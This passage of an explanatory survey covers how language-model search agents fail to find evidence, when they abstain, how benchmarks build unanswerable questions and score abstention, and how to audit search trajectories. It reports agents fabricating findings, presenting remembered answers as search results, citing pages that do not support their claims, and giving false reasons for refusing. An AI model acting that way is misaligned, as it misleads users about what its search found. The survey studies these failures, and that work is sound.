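# Abstaining after a failed or inconclusive search in language-model agents

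## How a search agent works and the ways its search can fail

A search agent is a language model that answers a question by repeatedly querying a search tool and reading the results before it replies. The "deep research" products of OpenAI and Google are well-known examples. When the searches do not find what the question needs, the agent can stop and tell the user so, which researchers call abstention. It can also make up an answer, fall back on something it learned in training, or keep searching until the software around it cuts it off. Researchers who study abstention look for ways to make agents stop and report the failure when the evidence is missing, without making them give up on questions that one more search would have settled.

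Language models without tools also invent facts, but a search agent leaves a record of what it looked up, so a person can check its reply against the results. Errors may also come from the question, the document collection, or the search tool.

### The search loop

The usual design goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), in which a language model wrote a short piece of reasoning and then an action, read the result, and repeated this until it finished. The model could search for a Wikipedia page by name, look up the next sentence on that page containing a given string, or finish with an answer. A handful of worked examples in the prompt was enough to get Google's PaLM model to behave this way.

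To answer the question "Which river runs through the birthplace of the composer of *The Planets*?", a search agent must find the town before it can look for the river. The agent first reasons that it needs the composer's birthplace, and sends the query "composer of The Planets birthplace". The tool returns a passage about Gustav Holst, which gives his birthplace as Cheltenham. The agent reasons that only the river is missing and sends a second query, "river Cheltenham". The tool returns a passage about the River Chelt, which flows through the town. The agent now has both facts and gives its final reply, "The River Chelt."

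The full record of one such attempt, including its reasoning, queries, results and final reply, is called a *trajectory*. This one is very short, but harder questions take dozens of searches. Many agents have a second tool that opens a whole document when the search results show only an extract.

In a search agent, the model writes queries and the surrounding software sends them to the search engine. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes this process as an algorithm. The model generates text until it closes either a query or an answer with a special marker. If it has written a query, the software extracts it, runs the search, adds the results to the text and lets the model continue from there. If it has written neither, the software inserts a line telling it to rethink, and the failed attempt still counts as an action. The loop ends when the model writes an answer or reaches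 a fixed maximum number of actions.

Software of this kind is called the agent's *harness*. It runs the tool calls and can also limit the model's actions, for instance by removing the search tool so that the model can only answer. The *budget* is the largest number of tool calls, or of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), that the agent may use on one question. Budgets vary widely. *BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) allowed three searches per question, while *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) allowed 128 turns and two and a half hours. A *stopping rule* is the condition under which the agent or its harness ends the search. The crudest rule is to stop when the budget runs out. Usually the harness lets the model decide, and the search ends when the model writes an answer.

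In this design, everything the model learns about the outside world during an attempt reaches it as text inserted after its query. The model gets no separate signal of whether the search worked unless someone builds one.

### Four causes of a failed search

A *failed search* is one that ends without enough evidence to answer the question. A search may fail because no answer exists, because the answer is missing from the source the agent searched, because the agent's queries missed it, or because the search tool is broken.

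Questions with no answer can be hard to spot. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) collects several hundred. One asks who won the 2030 World Cup, which hasn't been played yet. Another asks how many eggs tigers lay, which falsely assumes that they lay any. The collection also includes questions that leave out something essential. "What is the capital of Georgia?" has one answer for the country and another for the American state, and searching can't reveal which the user meant, so the sensible response is to ask.

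In a question with several steps, the unanswerable step may come after others that the agent can answer. The questions in *HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) place the unanswerable step at the start, middle or end of the chain. An agent asked how many people will live in Holst's birthplace in 2090 will easily identify Holst and Cheltenham, and by the time it reaches the population step it may have gathered a lot of material that looks like progress.

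An answer can also exist but be missing from the source the agent searches. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) calls this an index hole, meaning that the index, the searchable collection behind the tool, contains no passage that could answer the question. If an agent is asked about Cheltenham's river and searches a copy of Wikipedia that lacks the articles on both the town and the river, rephrasing the query will not help, even though any map would answer the question. Company document stores have such holes for most topics. An old snapshot has one for everything that happened after its date, and many research agents use a copy of Wikipedia from 2018.

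Even when the source contains the answer, the agent's queries may miss it. An agent that searches for "Holst river" might get passages about the composer's orchestral music and never reach the article on the town. Liu, Mao and colleagues use the term "retrieval gap" for wrong answers given without retrieving the necessary evidence, which they studied in a fixed collection where human annotators had marked the relevant documents. They distinguish this from a "utilization gap", in which the agent retrieves the evidence but still answers wrongly. More searching will not fix a utilization gap, because the search did not fail. After a badly aimed query, the agent should try a better one before abstaining.

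The tool can also fail. Sometimes the failure is obvious because the call times out or the server returns an error code. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, call these signalled failures and contrast them with calls that report success but return a value that is empty, garbled, out of date or blacked out. A tool failure that looks like success is a *silent failure*. For a search agent, the most common example is irrelevant passages returned as ordinary search results, but there are many others on the web. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (Zhang, 2026) examines pages that arrive with status code 200, which signals success, but lack the content the agent needs. Some contain only a test to prove that the visitor is human. Others show only menus and the word "Loading", because the article appears only after a script has run. Others are the site's home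 page, served in place of a page that no longer exists. Zhang found such pages common enough to distort measurements of the web.

Silent failures also occur in databases that an agent queries through a programming interface. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial people-search service that returned 28,417 records for the seniority level "vp" within a certain range of company sizes. The same search with "vice_president" returned zero. The service reported success both times. It recognizes only the abbreviation, but an agent that sees zero results could easily conclude that companies of that size have no vice presidents. When the caller wrote the size range with a hyphen instead of a comma, the service ignored the range and returned 160,884 records, the same number as with no range. This failure is arguably worse, because a long list of results is less likely to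 raise suspicion than an empty one.

The four causes of a failed search can overlap. The vice presidents example could be classed as a badly worded query just as well as a broken tool. The causes are mainly useful for deciding what might help. If the query was badly worded, the agent can reword it. It can try another source if the index lacks the answer, and a broken tool can be repaired or tried again later. If no answer exists, the agent should explain that to the user and stop.

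The agent often cannot tell which case it is in, because an ordinary search tool ranks whatever it has and returns the top few passages, however bad they are. Suppose its second query about Holst's birthplace returns five passages on cricket in Gloucestershire. The article on the river may be missing, the query may have been poor, or the retrieval software may have failed, and the five passages would look the same in each case. Similarly, a search for the winner in 2030 can return any number of pages about earlier tournaments. In the words of Chandradevan and colleagues, "a miss looks exactly like a hit". Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, make the same observation about stale indexes and retrievers that drift off topic. The agent still receives text, but the text no longer helps. The simple tool in *ReAct* was better than its successors in one respect,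 because when no page had the requested name it returned a list of similar names, which gave the agent some hint of a miss.

### How the attempt can end

Suppose the agent has found Cheltenham, but every query about the river has returned results about cricket. The table gives an invented reply for each way the attempt might end. The last row has a fuller version of the abstention.

| Ending | What the user receives |
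|---|---|
| Fabrication | "According to the article on Cheltenham, the River Severn runs through the town." |
| Answer from memory | "The River Chelt." |
| Search until the budget is gone | "Search limit reached. No answer available." |
| Abstention | "I don't know which river it is." |
| Abstention with a report of the failed search | "The composer is Gustav Holst, whose birthplace is Cheltenham. I searched Wikipedia four times for a river there and got only pages about cricket, so I can't tell you which river it is." |

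*Fabrication* means asserting a value or a finding that neither the results nor reliable knowledge supports. The Severn is a plausible wrong answer because it is a real river that flows through nearby Gloucester, and the Chelt runs into it. The made-up article would be a fabrication even if the river were correct. Chandradevan and colleagues give a real example from the *Search-R1* agent. After its tool had reported four times that it found nothing reliable, the agent wrote, "I found out that the father of Laertes is Polonius." This is true in *Hamlet*, but the agent's search had not found it, and a user who relied on the sentence would credit a source that did not exist. Negative findings can also be fabricated. "No river runs through Cheltenham" turns a failure to find a river into a claim that none exists, and the same thing happens in the vice presidents example.

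An *answer from memory* draws on what the model learned in training and has no support in the retrieved results. Here it happens to be right, but whether it is acceptable depends on what the user expects. Someone settling a quiz question will be content. Someone who asked for a search because the facts change, or because they need a source, has not got what they asked for. Memory can be out of date or wrong, and the user can't tell from the reply alone where the answer came from.

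Some agents never reach a conclusion. Zhang and colleagues show a trajectory in which Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, works on a two-step question with a search tool that the researchers had deliberately broken. The model describes every result as irrelevant. At the sixth step it writes down a relevant fact about the person in question from memory, but it keeps searching until it has used all eight actions. The harness determines what the user gets when the budget runs out. Chandradevan and colleagues had theirs insert a message after the last search to demand a final answer, so runs that exhausted their budget finished with one of the other endings. A run can also break off earlier, when the accumulated results exceed the amount of text the model can process.

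*Abstention* means ending without giving an answer and saying so, for example with "I don't know" or "not found". It is different from declining a harmful request, although papers often use the word "refusal" for both. A *report of a failed search* is an abstention that also includes what the agent searched, what it found and what remains unknown. These details are useful to the user. In the table, for example, the report gives the user half of the answer and a reason to try a map.

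An abstention can itself be misleading. Sethi and colleagues give the example of an agent that asks a banking tool for an account balance, receives garbled characters and replies that it is not able to access account balances. The agent is right to withhold the number, but its explanation is false, because the tool is designed to access balances. Other replies fall between an answer and an abstention, such as "It may be the Severn, but I could not confirm this." Sethi and colleagues put values given with a warning in a separate category, whereas the study of over-searching counts replies that express uncertainty or essential caveats as abstentions. Abstention rates from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

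### Why the user can hardly tell the endings apart

A user can see when an agent abstains, and can see when it has exhausted its search budget if the harness reports it. But when the agent gives an answer, the user can't tell from the wording whether the search supports it. "The River Severn" and "The River Chelt" are equally short and confident, and an answer based on a retrieved passage would look the same. A citation helps the user tell the difference only if they open it.

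The alternative is to read the trajectory, which few users will do. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SearchAuditor*, gathered 1,243 trajectories that had ended in a wrong answer. They averaged 73.1 messages and 65,100 tokens, or roughly 50,000 English words, and about three quarters of that text came from the tools. Liang and colleagues point out that search agents rarely crash; an early mistake carries through the later reasoning, and the final answer still reads fluently. An open-web search has no equivalent of the tests a programmer can run on code an agent has written. The agent's reasoning may also describe a finding that never occurred, as with Polonius, so a user has to check it against the search results. Liu, Yin and colleagues conclude that an agent should state openly when it has no answer, so that the user knows to look elsewhere.

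Many search agents learn the loop through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many questions, and training makes the attempts that score well more likely. The score is often an *outcome reward*, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Jin and colleagues compare the answer with a reference string, while *ReSearch* (2025) measures how much the two overlap and also checks the format. If the comparison requires an exact match, "I don't know" scores zero, as a wrong answer does, so the model gains nothing by abstaining.

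## Building questions whose search must fail, and scoring the replies

Most question-answering benchmarks score an abstention as zero, the same as a wrong answer, and so does an outcome reward. Testing whether an agent abstains when it should requires questions on which the search is bound to fail and a score that separates abstentions from wrong answers.

The tester has to arrange the failure beforehand, because a reply of "not found" doesn't reveal whether the article was missing or the agent searched badly. Here is a workable procedure, applied to the Holst question:

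1. Choose the cause of failure to test, in this case an index hole.
2. Check that the intact search tool can find the answer. If it never returns a passage naming the River Chelt, deleting that passage changes nothing.
3. Make one change that removes the answer. Here that means deleting every passage that names the Chelt, including those in the article on the town.
4. Search the altered index for the answer and its other names, to confirm that no copy is left.
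5. Ask the model the same question without a search tool, to learn whether it already knows the answer.
6. Run the agent on the intact and the altered version with the same prompt and budget, and score both.

### Three ways to make a search fail

The simplest method is to ask a question that nobody can answer, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. The tester doesn't have to alter any index, so the test also works on the live web. Asking about an invented subject has a similar effect. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a research assistant for small scientific groups, includes questions about papers that do not exist. Any DOI (the permanent identifier of a published paper) in the reply must then be a fabricated citation, which a simple program can detect.

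A model may recognize such questions from their wording before it searches, so a good score may be weak evidence of how the agent interprets poor search results. An agent that abstains on a question about the 2030 World Cup could still invent a river when the index has no article on Cheltenham.

Some of these questions also become answerable. An older dataset labeled "When did JJ die in Outerbanks?" unanswerable because the character was still alive in the television series. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues removed it from their own test because a search might now turn up his death. The World Cup question will become answerable in 2030. Other labels are faulty from the start. The team that built *HopRefusalBench* checked 89 of its questions by hand and found that nine failed the quality criteria.

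Deleting the evidence leaves an ordinary question that the agent can't reject just by reading it. The tester can ask it twice, with and without the evidence, and attribute any difference to the deletion. But well-known facts appear in many places, so the answer may survive the deletion. Chandradevan and colleagues started from 748 questions whose answers ranked high in the intact index. After they deleted the relevant articles, only 257 had no other copy of the answer among the next 50 passages. They also filtered out any later result that contained the answer. Filtering out every passage that contained a year or "yes" would have emptied much of the index, so they had already dropped questions with those answers. *MuninAI* uses a copy of its library with 49 papers removed, and checks before every run that each of those papers is in the original and not in the copy.

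Deleting the relevant passages doesn't remove the answer from the model's memory. Without those passages, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 still answered about 41% of Chandradevan and colleagues' questions correctly. A score based only on the final answer would count those as successes, even though the searches had found nothing.

The right reply also depends on how the question was built. *DeepSearchQA* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, distinguishes not having found something yet from knowing that it does not exist. After a deletion, the agent can justify only "not found", but on the question about tigers' eggs, it should say that tigers don't lay any.

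In the remaining construction, the tester intercepts calls to a working tool and returns an error, an empty result or garbled text. This gives the tester close control over the kind of failure the agent meets. Sethi and colleagues asked about invented accounts and products so that the agent could not answer from memory, forced at least one tool call, and returned the same unusable result on every retry. Each task had one tool that looked up one value, so the test can't show whether an agent would reword a query or try a better source.

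An agent may never encounter an injected fault. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) attached two kinds of fault to tools that the task called for, but these fired in only 71% and 74% of trials. Counting the remaining trials as tests of failure would overstate how well the agent handles faults. Another fault in the study shifted a returned number by 20% to 60%. An agent with no second source may have no reason to doubt such a number, so repeating it is weak evidence of dishonesty.

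In 336 of Sethi and colleagues' 1,024 items, the question asked for something outside the tool's stated purpose. An agent that blamed the tool's limits was therefore telling the truth, even though the researchers had planned a different fault. They based their main analysis on the other 688 items.

Repeated failure by one model is a poor basis for labelling a test question unanswerable. A model that answers a question correctly one time in five will fail eight attempts in a row about 17% of the time (0.8 to the eighth power), and a stronger model may succeed on its first attempt. Liu, Yin and colleagues use a similar rule in training, treating a question as beyond the model's reach if none of its eight attempts is correct. That makes sense for a reward, which concerns only the model being trained.

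Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, object that artificial unanswerable questions rest on human rules of thumb that don't carry over between models of different ability. A weak agent should also abstain on some questions that have answers, because it would get them wrong. An evaluation should include both kinds of question, but the tester should record which label means "the source lacks the answer" and which means "this agent did not find it".

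### Why each question needs an answerable counterpart

On a test containing only unanswerable questions, an agent that always abstains gets full marks. Even a moderate abstention rate is hard to interpret without a comparison. In *EchoSpec* (2026), a study of how search agents weigh evidence, every tested model abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the primary evidence was deleted than when it was intact. If an agent abstains on half of the questions when the evidence is deleted and on over 40% of them when it is intact, the first rate alone makes the agent look more careful than it is.

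*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores agents on 263 pairs of tasks, which include actions such as sending an email as well as requests for information. The tasks in each pair differ in a single detail that makes one of them wrong to carry out. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it carries out the sound task and abstains on the flawed one, so an agent that always acts or always abstains scores zero. An agent that ignores the content and acts with probability *p* gets both right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%. Of the 17 models tested, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%.

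When a question is unanswerable because its evidence was removed from the index, the closest answerable counterpart is the same question with the evidence restored. A question that is unanswerable by nature, such as how many eggs a tiger lays, has no such counterpart because adding documents to the index can't make it answerable. The tester has to find a different, similar question that can be answered.

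### OverSearchQA

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues did this on a large scale in OverSearchQA, the set of 1,188 questions from their study of over-searching. Half of the questions are unanswerable. Of these, 146 ask for something nobody knows, 192 contain a false premise, and 256 leave out something essential, like the question about the capital of Georgia.

The researchers took the unanswerable questions from existing datasets, filtered them by hand, and then looked for answerable partners. Some datasets already included them. For the others, the researchers used an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar, to find the 30 nearest questions in three ordinary question-answering datasets. They kept candidates whose length was within 50% of the original's. For example, the question about tigers' eggs is paired with one about how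 many cubs a tiger gives birth to.

This matching makes it hard for a model to tell the two halves apart by topic or length, but the three categories still differ in difficulty. Without search, models answered 73.8% of the partners of underspecified questions but 40.7% of the partners of questions about unknowns. Comparing the same questions with and without search is therefore safer than comparing one category with another.

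Nine models from 2024 and 2025 answered every question both ways. They ranged from open models with three billion parameters to Qwen3-235B and OpenAI's o4-mini, which is trained to reason at length before it answers. A model could call the search tool up to ten times, and each call returned three passages from an August 2025 copy of Wikipedia.

GPT-4o-mini, which was also one of the nine models under test, judged whether each answer was correct and whether each reply counted as an abstention. When the researchers compared three judges, pairs of them agreed on average on 89.4% of the correctness labels and 92.3% of the abstention labels. Agreement with a human annotator on 100 replies was lower, at 84%. In ten of the 16 disagreements, the judge labeled a reply an abstention when the human did not, so it overstated the abstention rate on that sample by about four points. Because the same judge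 scored every reply, some of this error should cancel when comparing a model's results with and without search.

The table gives the average results in percent. Abstention accuracy is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained.

| Category | Answer accuracy without search | Answer accuracy with search | Abstention accuracy without search | Abstention accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
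| Answer unknown | 40.7 | 60.2 | 65.0 | 60.4 |
| False premise | 50.8 | 65.3 | 69.6 | 60.7 |
| Underspecified | 73.8 | 80.6 | 27.7 | 22.0 |
| Overall | 55.5 | 68.8 | 54.7 | 47.7 |

Search helped models answer questions and made them less likely to abstain. Without search, Kimi-K2 responded to a request for the coordinates of Atlantis by saying that no location had ever been confirmed. After one search, it gave the coordinates of the Richat Structure, a rock formation in Mauritania.

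The average exaggerates the loss for most models because Hermes3-3B, one of the smallest, fell from 60.8% to 27.5% in abstention accuracy with search. The other eight averaged 52.7% without search and 50.2% with it. Seven of those eight also got worse, but the typical loss was two or three points rather than seven.

Models abstain poorly even without a search tool. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models without search on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Larger models abstained hardly any better than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, and often gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped.

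OverSearchQA borrows its categories from this benchmark but leaves out questions whose answers have changed since the model's training. A model without tools should abstain on those questions, but a search agent can look up the new answers. A test set for models without tools therefore needs checking before anyone uses it on search agents.

*HopRefusalBench* found that newer models also abstain less with search. On its 889 multi-step questions, nine of ten models gave fewer correct refusals with search than without. The exception, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, was also the best model, but it reached only 42.9%. Part of the decline reflects the harness, which did not ask for a final reply when an agent had used all eight searches. Qwen3.6-27B ended 54.8% of its runs that way, and some of those might have become abstentions if it had been asked for an answer. GPT-5.4 almost never ran out of searches,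 and its correct-refusal rate fell only from 28.5% to 25.2%.

### More searches, noisier sources and better prompts

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues also varied the number of searches that o4-mini could make, from none to 19. Answer accuracy jumped with the first search and leveled off after about seven. Abstention accuracy gradually fell from 52.3% to 46.3%. The average of the two peaked at 60.85% with three searches, only one point higher than with one search.

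Meanwhile, the number of tokens per correct reply rose steadily, from 722 without search to about 9,100 with a limit of 19. The researchers counted each search as 500 tokens and each token the model read as a quarter of a token. They counted an abstention on an unanswerable question as a correct reply.

When the researchers replaced Wikipedia with a noisier collection of general web text, six models used 3.6 times as many tokens per correct reply, but their average abstention accuracy barely changed, from 50.2% to 50.1%. Of the four sources tested, live web search gave the highest answer accuracy (72.3%) and the lowest abstention accuracy (46.5%). The researchers suggest that uniformly poor results may help a model notice that a question has no answer, while the web returns a mixture of good and misleading material.

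Abstention rates may also be low because people seldom write down what nobody knows. For unanswerable questions, only 13 to 22 percent of the retrieved documents gave any sign that the question was flawed or had no known answer. Models abstained 89 to 99 percent of the time when all the documents they retrieved gave such a sign, and 16 to 20 percent of the time when none did.

These figures come from different questions, and an obviously flawed question may be both easier to reject and more likely to have such documents written about it. The effect was much smaller in a more direct test, in which the researchers added ten artificial documents per question explaining why the information was unavailable. Abstention accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.8%. The researchers suspect that the search tool ranked many of these documents too low to reach the models.

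Changing the prompt worked better. The table shows averages for six models with search.

| Prompt | Answer accuracy (%) | Abstention accuracy (%) | Tokens per correct reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.4 | 50.2 | 733 |
| Warning that the question may be unanswerable | 69.9 | 60.2 | 555 |
| Warning with worked examples | 69.6 | 63.4 | 584 |
| Separate step in which the model first judges whether the question is answerable | 69.9 | 61.5 | 664 |

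Overall, each change raised abstention accuracy by at least ten points and lowered answer accuracy by less than two, though some models lost more. With the simple warning, Llama-3.3-70B gained 17.2 points on the unanswerable questions and lost 5.5 on the answerable ones.

It is unclear how far these gains would extend to other failed searches. The question in one worked example, who will be president of the United States in 2050, closely resembles the test questions about the future. With a question about the river in Cheltenham, an agent can learn only from the search results that the index lacks the answer. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues deliberately excluded retrieval failures from OverSearchQA, so an agent that does well on it still needs to be tested with deleted evidence.

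### Labeling the replies

At a minimum, scorers should label each reply as right, wrong or abstained. Runs that use up their budget without a reply should have a fourth label, because an agent that never reached a decision has not told the user anything.

Hedged answers need a rule before scoring starts. Under OverSearchQA's judge instructions, "It may be the Severn" is incorrect when the question is answerable and the reference answer is the Chelt. On an unanswerable question, a similar reply with enough caveats can pass as an abstention. Sethi and colleagues avoid this by labeling hedged values separately. When calculating how often an agent is dishonest, they count both fabrications and refusals that give a false reason.

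The reason for abstaining can also matter. Suppose an agent must find how many people will live in Holst's birthplace in 2090, and it abstains because it can't identify the birthplace, which is a step that has an answer. *HopRefusalBench* counts this refusal as a failure, along with refusals that are vague or give another wrong reason. Each model gave the right reason in between 84.7% and 98.4% of its refusals, so wrong or vague reasons affected the scores much less than failures to refuse did.

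### Five scores and what they hide

Suppose an agent is asked *N* questions and gives *R* right answers, *W* wrong answers and *A* abstentions. Liu, Yin and colleagues use the first four of these scores, taking the reliability score from earlier work. Zhang, Fan and colleagues introduced the fifth, the harmonic mean of precision and accuracy, which is low if either is low.

- Accuracy = *R* / *N*
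- Precision = *R* / (*R* + *W*)
- Abstention rate = *A* / *N*
- Reliability = (1 − abstention rate) × precision + abstention rate × accuracy
- RA-F1 = 2 × precision × accuracy / (precision + accuracy)

"Precision" here means the share of the agent's answers that were right, whereas *AbstentionBench* uses the word for the share of abstentions that were appropriate.

The table applies the scores to three invented agents, each facing the same 100 answerable questions.

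| Agent | Right / wrong / abstained | Accuracy | Precision | Abstention rate | Reliability | RA-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 55 / 45 / 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Sometimes abstains | 50 / 25 / 25 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.57 |
| Mostly abstains | 25 / 10 / 65 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.37 |

For the agent that sometimes abstains, reliability is 0.75 × 0.667 + 0.25 × 0.50, which comes to 0.625.

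The agent that always answers ranks first on accuracy, which doesn't penalize its 45 wrong answers. Precision is highest for the agent that mostly abstains, but it doesn't account for the 65 users left without an answer. An agent could reach a precision of 1 by answering one easy question and abstaining on the other 99. The abstention rate doesn't measure whether the agent was right to abstain.

Reliability and RA-F1 both give a higher score to the agent that sometimes abstains, which gave up five right answers to avoid 20 wrong ones. The first term of the reliability formula is the share of questions answered multiplied by the share of those answers that are right. This product equals accuracy, so the whole score reduces to accuracy × (1 + abstention rate). RA-F1 reduces to accuracy / (1 − half the abstention rate). Both scores are accuracy plus a bonus for abstaining, and reliability gives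 the larger bonus.

The size of the bonus reflects a judgment about how bad wrong answers are, which the user may not share. An agent with 75 right and 25 wrong answers has a reliability of 0.75, and so does one with 50 right answers and 50 abstentions. The first is clearly better for a pub quiz, but most people would want the second for drug doses. Reliability and RA-F1 can also rank agents differently. An agent with 46 right answers, 29 wrong ones and 25 abstentions scores higher than the agent that always answers on reliability (0.575 to 0.55) but lower on RA-F1 (0.53 to 0.55).

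None of the five scores depends on which questions had answers. Suppose 25 of the 100 questions are unanswerable. One agent abstains on exactly those and answers 50 of the remaining 75 correctly. Another invents answers to all 25 unanswerable questions, abstains on 25 that it could have looked up, and gets the other 50 right. Both end with 50 right, 25 wrong and 25 abstained, so all five scores are identical.

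The combined scores also penalize a perfect agent on a test that mixes answerable and unanswerable questions. If half the questions are unanswerable, an agent that handles every question correctly gets a reliability of 0.75 and an RA-F1 of 0.67. Better options for such a test are to report answer accuracy and abstention accuracy separately, as OverSearchQA does, or to give credit only for complete pairs, as *AGENTABSTAIN* does.

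## Finding unsupported answers in an agent's search record

Scores show how often an agent answers when it should abstain, but not what went wrong in a particular run. They also miss correct answers that the search results don't support. To find these answers, someone has to compare the reply with the trajectory.

### A five-step check

The check starts from the agent's answer and works back to the text that the search tool returned.

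1. Split the question into conditions that a candidate answer can meet or fail separately.
2. For each condition, look for retrieved text showing that the candidate meets it. Mark the condition as supported, unsupported or contradicted. The agent's own reasoning doesn't count as evidence.
3. Find where the candidate first appeared. A name that turns up in a query or in the reasoning before any result contains it probably came from memory.
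4. Open each citation and check that the passage supports the exact claim attached to it. If it doesn't, look for another result that does.
5. If any condition is unsupported or contradicted, find the first point at which the agent treated it as settled.

The annotation guidelines in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), a study of citation mistakes in research reports, also recommend searching for paraphrases of a claim's key terms, because the agent may have reworded its source. Checkers should also look for citations in neighboring sentences and in any list at the end.

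In an invented example, a user asks an agent, "Which composer, born in Gloucestershire in the 1870s, was head of music at a London girls' school and wrote an opera based on the *Mahabharata*?" The answer is Gustav Holst, but the index contains nothing about him. The agent searches for composers born in Gloucestershire and finds Ralph Vaughan Williams. It then searches for Vaughan Williams and girls' schools, and for his operas. It answers "Ralph Vaughan Williams" and cites a page about a school in London.

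| Condition | What the results contain | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Born in Gloucestershire | His birthplace, Down Ampney in Gloucestershire | Supported |
| Born in the 1870s | His year of birth, 1872 | Supported |
| Head of music at a London girls' school | A report that the school's choir sang his songs | Unsupported |
| Opera based on the *Mahabharata* | A full list of his operas and their sources, without the *Mahabharata* | Contradicted |

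The candidate, Vaughan Williams, first appeared in a search result, so the agent did not start from a guess. The cited page mentions both him and a London girls' school, so it looks relevant, but it contains nothing about him working there. The error came after the second search, when the agent wrote that it had confirmed the school. It should have abstained and reported that Vaughan Williams matched only the birthplace and the decade.

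The same question can produce four different errors:

| Error | Example | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Committing to a partial match | The agent names Vaughan Williams after confirming only his birthplace and decade | Some conditions have no support |
| Presenting a remembered fact as a finding | "The search results identify Gustav Holst" | No result mentions Holst |
| Misreading evidence | The agent takes the choir's concert as proof that he taught at the school | The cited passage does not support the claim |
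| Carrying an early error forward | The agent searches only for operas he wrote "while teaching at the school" | Later queries assume something that no result established |

One run can contain several of these. Here the agent misread the page about the school and then committed to a partial match.

### Candidates that meet only some of the conditions

An agent can easily find a partial match for a question with several obscure clues, because many candidates fit one or two of them. BrowseComp-Plus pairs 830 such questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents, and people have marked which documents matter for each question.

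In *From Crawled to Published*, Chen, Bilal and colleagues (2026) gave 100 of these questions to GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, as a baseline for their own retrieval system. GPT-5 mini searched the live web instead of the fixed collection. The prompt required it to search every time, answer only from the results, and commit to a single answer if the question was ambiguous.

Of the model's 63 failures, 33 were non-answers, such as "could not find a single person who satisfies all parts of your query". In the other 30, the model named a wrong person or thing that fitted some of the clues. For example, asked for a birth name, it gave the singer Amaarae (real name Ama Serwah Genfi) when the correct answer was Emmanuel Kwesi Danso Arthur Junior.

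Slightly more than half of the failures were therefore honest, although the scoring treated all 63 alike. The split comes from one older model and a small sample, so it may not hold for other agents. All 30 wrong answers cited at least one source, so a reader could not have spotted them by looking for missing citations. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) describes a similar pattern in 14 models that write research reports. Their links usually worked and led to relevant pages, but the pages supported the models' claims less often, and this support declined as the models searched more.

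Newer and stronger agents also commit to partial matches. Liu, Mao and colleagues describe a BrowseComp-Plus question whose answer is the mountain bluebird, the state bird of Idaho. The clues included the height of the capitol, a population growth rate, the year the governor married, and a border with a region of a neighboring country. GLM 5.1, the most accurate of their six agents, took the border clue to mean the state could be outside the United States. It settled on Uttarakhand in India, explained away the clues that didn't fit, and answered with the Himalayan monal. Kimi K2.6 tested one state after another against the clues and reached Idaho with almost the same number of searches (37 against 38).

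*K-BrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark set in Korean contexts, calls this pattern "candidate capture". Once an agent accepts a candidate, its later searches cover only material about that candidate, so the answer gains citations without meeting all of the question's conditions. *TreeSeeker* (2026) points out that an agent can keep adding evidence for two or three clues without checking whether the candidate meets all five conditions or only two. Its remedy is to keep several candidates open and then search for the clue that distinguishes them.

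Liang and colleagues collected 1,243 wrong runs from eight models, including GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and classified them by six root causes. Mishandled candidates were the most common cause, at 27.2%. Neglected conditions were a separate category, so partial matches may account for a larger share.

### Remembered answers when the evidence is gone

In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), researchers asked whether agents discover answers or mostly confirm what they already remember. They removed every document marked as supporting the answer from the BrowseComp-Plus index and left only irrelevant and misleading ones. Six models from 2026 made four attempts at each question with this index and four more without tools.

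Without tools, the models correctly answered an average of 26.1% of the questions in at least one of the four attempts. With the altered index, the average was 6.2%. MiniMax M2.5 had the largest drop, from 44.5% to 8.0%.

The researchers conclude that misleading results pulled the agents away from correct answers they already had. That may well have happened, but the prompts also differed. The prompt without tools told the model to make its best educated guess, while the default search prompt asked it to cross-check credible sources and avoid unsupported speculation. A model that abstained for lack of evidence would have scored zero, so part of the 20-point drop could reflect justified abstention. The 6.2% is also less reassuring than it looks, because those correct answers had little or no support in the results.

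The researchers also traced where the key information in each query first appeared, this time with the evidence available. For every model, more than half of the queries used key information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, and the share passed 60% later in the runs. Guessing a candidate and then checking it is a sensible way to search, as long as the agent drops the guess when the check fails.

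The four models examined used only 25% to 32% of the supporting evidence they retrieved. The researchers counted evidence as used if it appeared in the reasoning or answer within the next three rounds, so they may have missed later uses.

To keep models from answering from memory, the team wrote 335 new questions that depend on little-known facts from the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, the best of 11 models, GPT-5.4, averaged 43.2%, and every model scored 14 to 36 points lower than on the original BrowseComp questions. Human searchers solved about the same share of both sets (31% and 30%), which suggests that the new questions are not simply harder. The new questions also make a trajectory easier to interpret, because a model is unlikely to have correctly recalled an answer that its search results don't support.

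### Evidence never found and evidence misread

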